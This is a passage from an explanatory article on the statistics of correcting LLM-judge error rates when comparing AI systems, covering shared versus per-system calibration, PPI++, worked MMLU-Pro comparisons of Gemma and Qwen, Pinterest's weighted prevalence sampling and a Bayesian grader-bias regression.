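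Fiedler tested this in two sets of simulations where the systems' true accuracies differed by five points and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. In the first set, J was always 0.05 higher for one system than for the other, while the overall level of J varied. The 95% intervals from the shared adjusted count missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and more often still at low values. In the second set, J was 0.3 for the first system, and the gap in J grew from zero to 0.3. At the largest gap, the shared correction had more bias than the raw rates, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system performed well in both sets.

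When sensitivity and specificity are equal and the error rate e is below one half, the size of the bias for one system is the gap between J and J′ multiplied by (½ − e) and divided by J′. With a gap of 0.05 and a J′ of 0.3, the bias is 3.3 percentage points at an error rate of 30% and 7.5 points at 5%. The bias from a small mismatch can therefore exceed the difference a developer is trying to measure, especially between faithful systems.

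### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared version, Fiedler used the judge's rates on Qwen's answers to correct the results for both models, as if Qwen were an existing system and Gemma a new one without labels.

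The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The J gap is Gemma's J minus Qwen's. Brackets contain 95% intervals. The PPI++ column uses the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the models. The separate adjusted counts use twice as many.

| Subject | True difference | J gap | Raw | Shared adjusted count | Separate adjusted counts | PPI++ |
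|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | +4.8 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | +14.9 (+6 to +24) |
| Maths | +0.3 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12 to +32) | −7.3 (−29 to +12) | +4.4 (−5 to +13) |
| Law | +2.6 | −0.04 (−0.15 to +0.07) | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7 to +37) | −13.0 (−46 to +25) | +1.1 (−8 to +10) |

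In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with the interval for the difference far below zero. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because the correction used Qwen's rates, it counted many of Gemma's rejected correct answers as mistakes. The bias formula predicts an estimate for Gemma about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24.4%, while Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

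Separate adjusted counts avoided the confident wrong answer, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead by 10 points. Much of that error seems to come from an unlucky split of the questions. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that Gemma led by 12.6 points on the calibration questions but 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, so its estimate stayed close to the calibration result.

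The raw difference in accuracy between Gemma and Qwen on law was almost exactly right, but only because the two errors happened to be nearly the same size. The raw accuracies were about 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, while the true ones were 33% and 31%.

These results come from a question-answering task in which the judge had no source document to check against, and its J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. They show how a shared correction can reverse a comparison, but they don't measure how much a faithfulness judge's rates differ between systems.

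### Checking J and its parts

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be high enough for stable estimates, and the gap in J between the systems should be small relative to its uncertainty. Both figures need confidence intervals. In biology, the comparison clearly fails the second check because the interval for the gap excludes zero. In maths, the interval includes zero, yet the shared correction still produced a difference of nearly nine points between two almost equal models. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the comparison.

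The gap in J can also mislead because opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity cancel out in J but add up in the bias formula. In engineering, the judge's sensitivity was 70.5% for Gemma and 65.0% for Qwen, while its specificity was 63.7% for Gemma and 79.6% for Qwen. The gap in J was not significant, yet with these rates the shared correction overstates Gemma's accuracy by 12 to 36 points, whatever its true accuracy is.

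Faithfulness judges are prone to this pattern. Splitting the source lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's sensitivity and raised its specificity, and paraphrasing tends to do the same. In the 500-token test, J fell only from 0.51 to 0.48, but correcting with the old rates would have made the estimate almost 14 points too high. Developers should therefore compare q1 and q0 separately.

These comparisons need a lot of labels. Suppose a developer labels 200 claims from each of two systems, 5% of the claims are unsupported, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The 95% interval for the gap in J extends about 0.41 either way, because each sample contains only about ten unsupported claims. The interval for the gap in sensitivity extends only six points either way, but an undetected gap of that size would still bias the corrected rate by 9.5 points. Counting the unsupported claims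 among the 200 labels gives each system's error rate to within about three points.

So if a developer labels enough of a system's outputs to justify reusing a calibration set, those labels already give a better estimate for that system. Reuse saves work only on later systems that the developer assumes are similar.

### Rates for the wrong unit

A correction can also fail because the calibration set and the flag rate use different units. In *Catching One in Five*, reviewers read an ordering agent's conversations and listed recurring patterns of failure. The judge had caught two of the nine patterns in one batch, or 22%. The paper used values of 18% to 22% in its illustrative correction of a flag rate, but that correction requires the share of faulty turns, rather than patterns, that the judge catches. The paper calls this share sensitivity because it counts a defect as the positive result.

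The share of patterns caught can differ widely from the share of turns caught. If the two patterns made up half of all faulty turns, and the judge flagged every one of those, it would catch 50% of faulty turns. If it flagged each of the nine patterns once in every 20 occurrences, it would catch all the patterns but only 5% of the turns. Assuming no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50% if the judge catches a fifth of faulty turns, but 20% if it catches half. The paper acknowledges that the two shares don't match, and that it assumed the judge's false-alarm rate instead of measuring it. It estimates a proper calibration would take about 200 labelled turns.

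The same mistake is easy to make with claims and responses. In the earlier example, 34% of eight-claim responses were unfaithful and the judge flagged 67%. Correcting that 67% with the judge's error rates for single claims gives 95%.

### Drawing the calibration sample

A set of labelled examples chosen for convenience may contain too many hard cases or long sources. Suppose long sources account for 20% of a system's claims but half of the calibration set, and the judge accepts 95% of supported claims from short sources and 85% from long ones. Its average sensitivity is then 0.90 on the calibration set but 0.93 on the system's claims. If 10% of the system's claims are unsupported and the judge flags 70% of those whatever the source length (a specificity of 0.70), it flags 13.3% of all claims. The correction lowers this to 5.5%, which is further from the true 10%. Weighting the calibration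 examples to match the system's mix of sources brings the corrected estimate back to 10%.

Pinterest has applied this principle to measuring how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a daily sample in which content with more views or a higher risk score is more likely to be selected. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. People check a random part of the same sample, and those checks get the same weights, so the estimated sensitivity and specificity apply to the content that users saw.

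This approach can also help with rare errors. Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. A developer could do something similar with a judge's flags. Suppose the judge flags 130 of 1,000 claims, including 35 of the 50 that are unsupported. Labelling all 130 and every tenth accepted claim takes 217 labels and finds about 36 unsupported claims, whereas a random sample of that size would find about 11. Without weights, the judge's specificity would appear to be about 96%. Counting each labelled accepted claim ten times gives the correct 70%, on average.

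The weights make the result noisy, because one missed error found among the accepted claims counts as ten. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%, but very heavy use produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the one from moderate use.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias is nearly as large as the smallest change they need to detect. The judge in the last example wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and has a flag rate of 13%, so by this rule the developer would correct from the start. Most of the labels should then go to supported claims, because a small error in the false-alarm rate matters most when violations are rare.

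### Modelling the judge's errors

A developer can assume that the judge's rates are the same among claims of similar length or style, rather than everywhere. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also leaves to future work errors that vary with the item and differences in style between the two datasets.

The simplest version uses separate calibration sets for short and long sources. With more factors, the number of combinations grows quickly, but a regression can share information between them. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a Bayesian regression that predicts each score from the grader, the system that wrote the response, and features of the response such as its length.

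One term in the regression measures whether the automatic grader is generally stricter or more lenient than people. Another measures whether a particular grader treats a particular system differently. The second term matters more for a correction shared across systems, because such a correction can account for strictness that is the same for every system but not for differences between systems. The regression can also estimate how strongly each grader favours long answers. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which shows when there are too few labels to estimate the effect reliably.

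All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the regression but not how well it corrects real automatic graders. The main example starts with 100 responses graded by both a person and an automatic grader. In a later test for self-preference, the ranges for the grader's treatment of the two systems partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

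To use this approach for faithfulness, a developer could model the judge's chance of accepting a claim separately for supported and unsupported claims. In a logistic regression, each factor adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of acceptance, ln(p/(1 − p)). A sensitivity of 0.95 on short sources corresponds to log-odds of 2.9, and 0.85 on long ones to 1.7. If the log-odds fall steadily with length, they are 2.3 for a source halfway between, which gives a sensitivity of 0.91, even if the calibration set has no sources of that length. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the assumption about length. Position is harder to include because someone first has to locate the evidence for each claim.

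The table shows what these choices would cost for six systems, at 200 labels for each calibration set.

| Approach | Human labels | What must stay the same |
|---|---:|---|
| One shared set | 200 | The judge's rates across all systems and lengths |
| One set for short sources and one for long | 400 | The judge's rates across systems at each length |
| One set per system | 1,200 | The kind of material each system receives |
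| One set per system and length | 2,400 | The kind of material at each length |
| Regression on system and length | Probably between 200 and 2,400 | The effects included in the model |

Drawing the calibration sample the same way as the new data doesn't increase any of these label totals, but someone has to draw and label a new sample when the material changes. If each system has its own labeled set, the developer can use PPI++ or count the unsupported claims directly.
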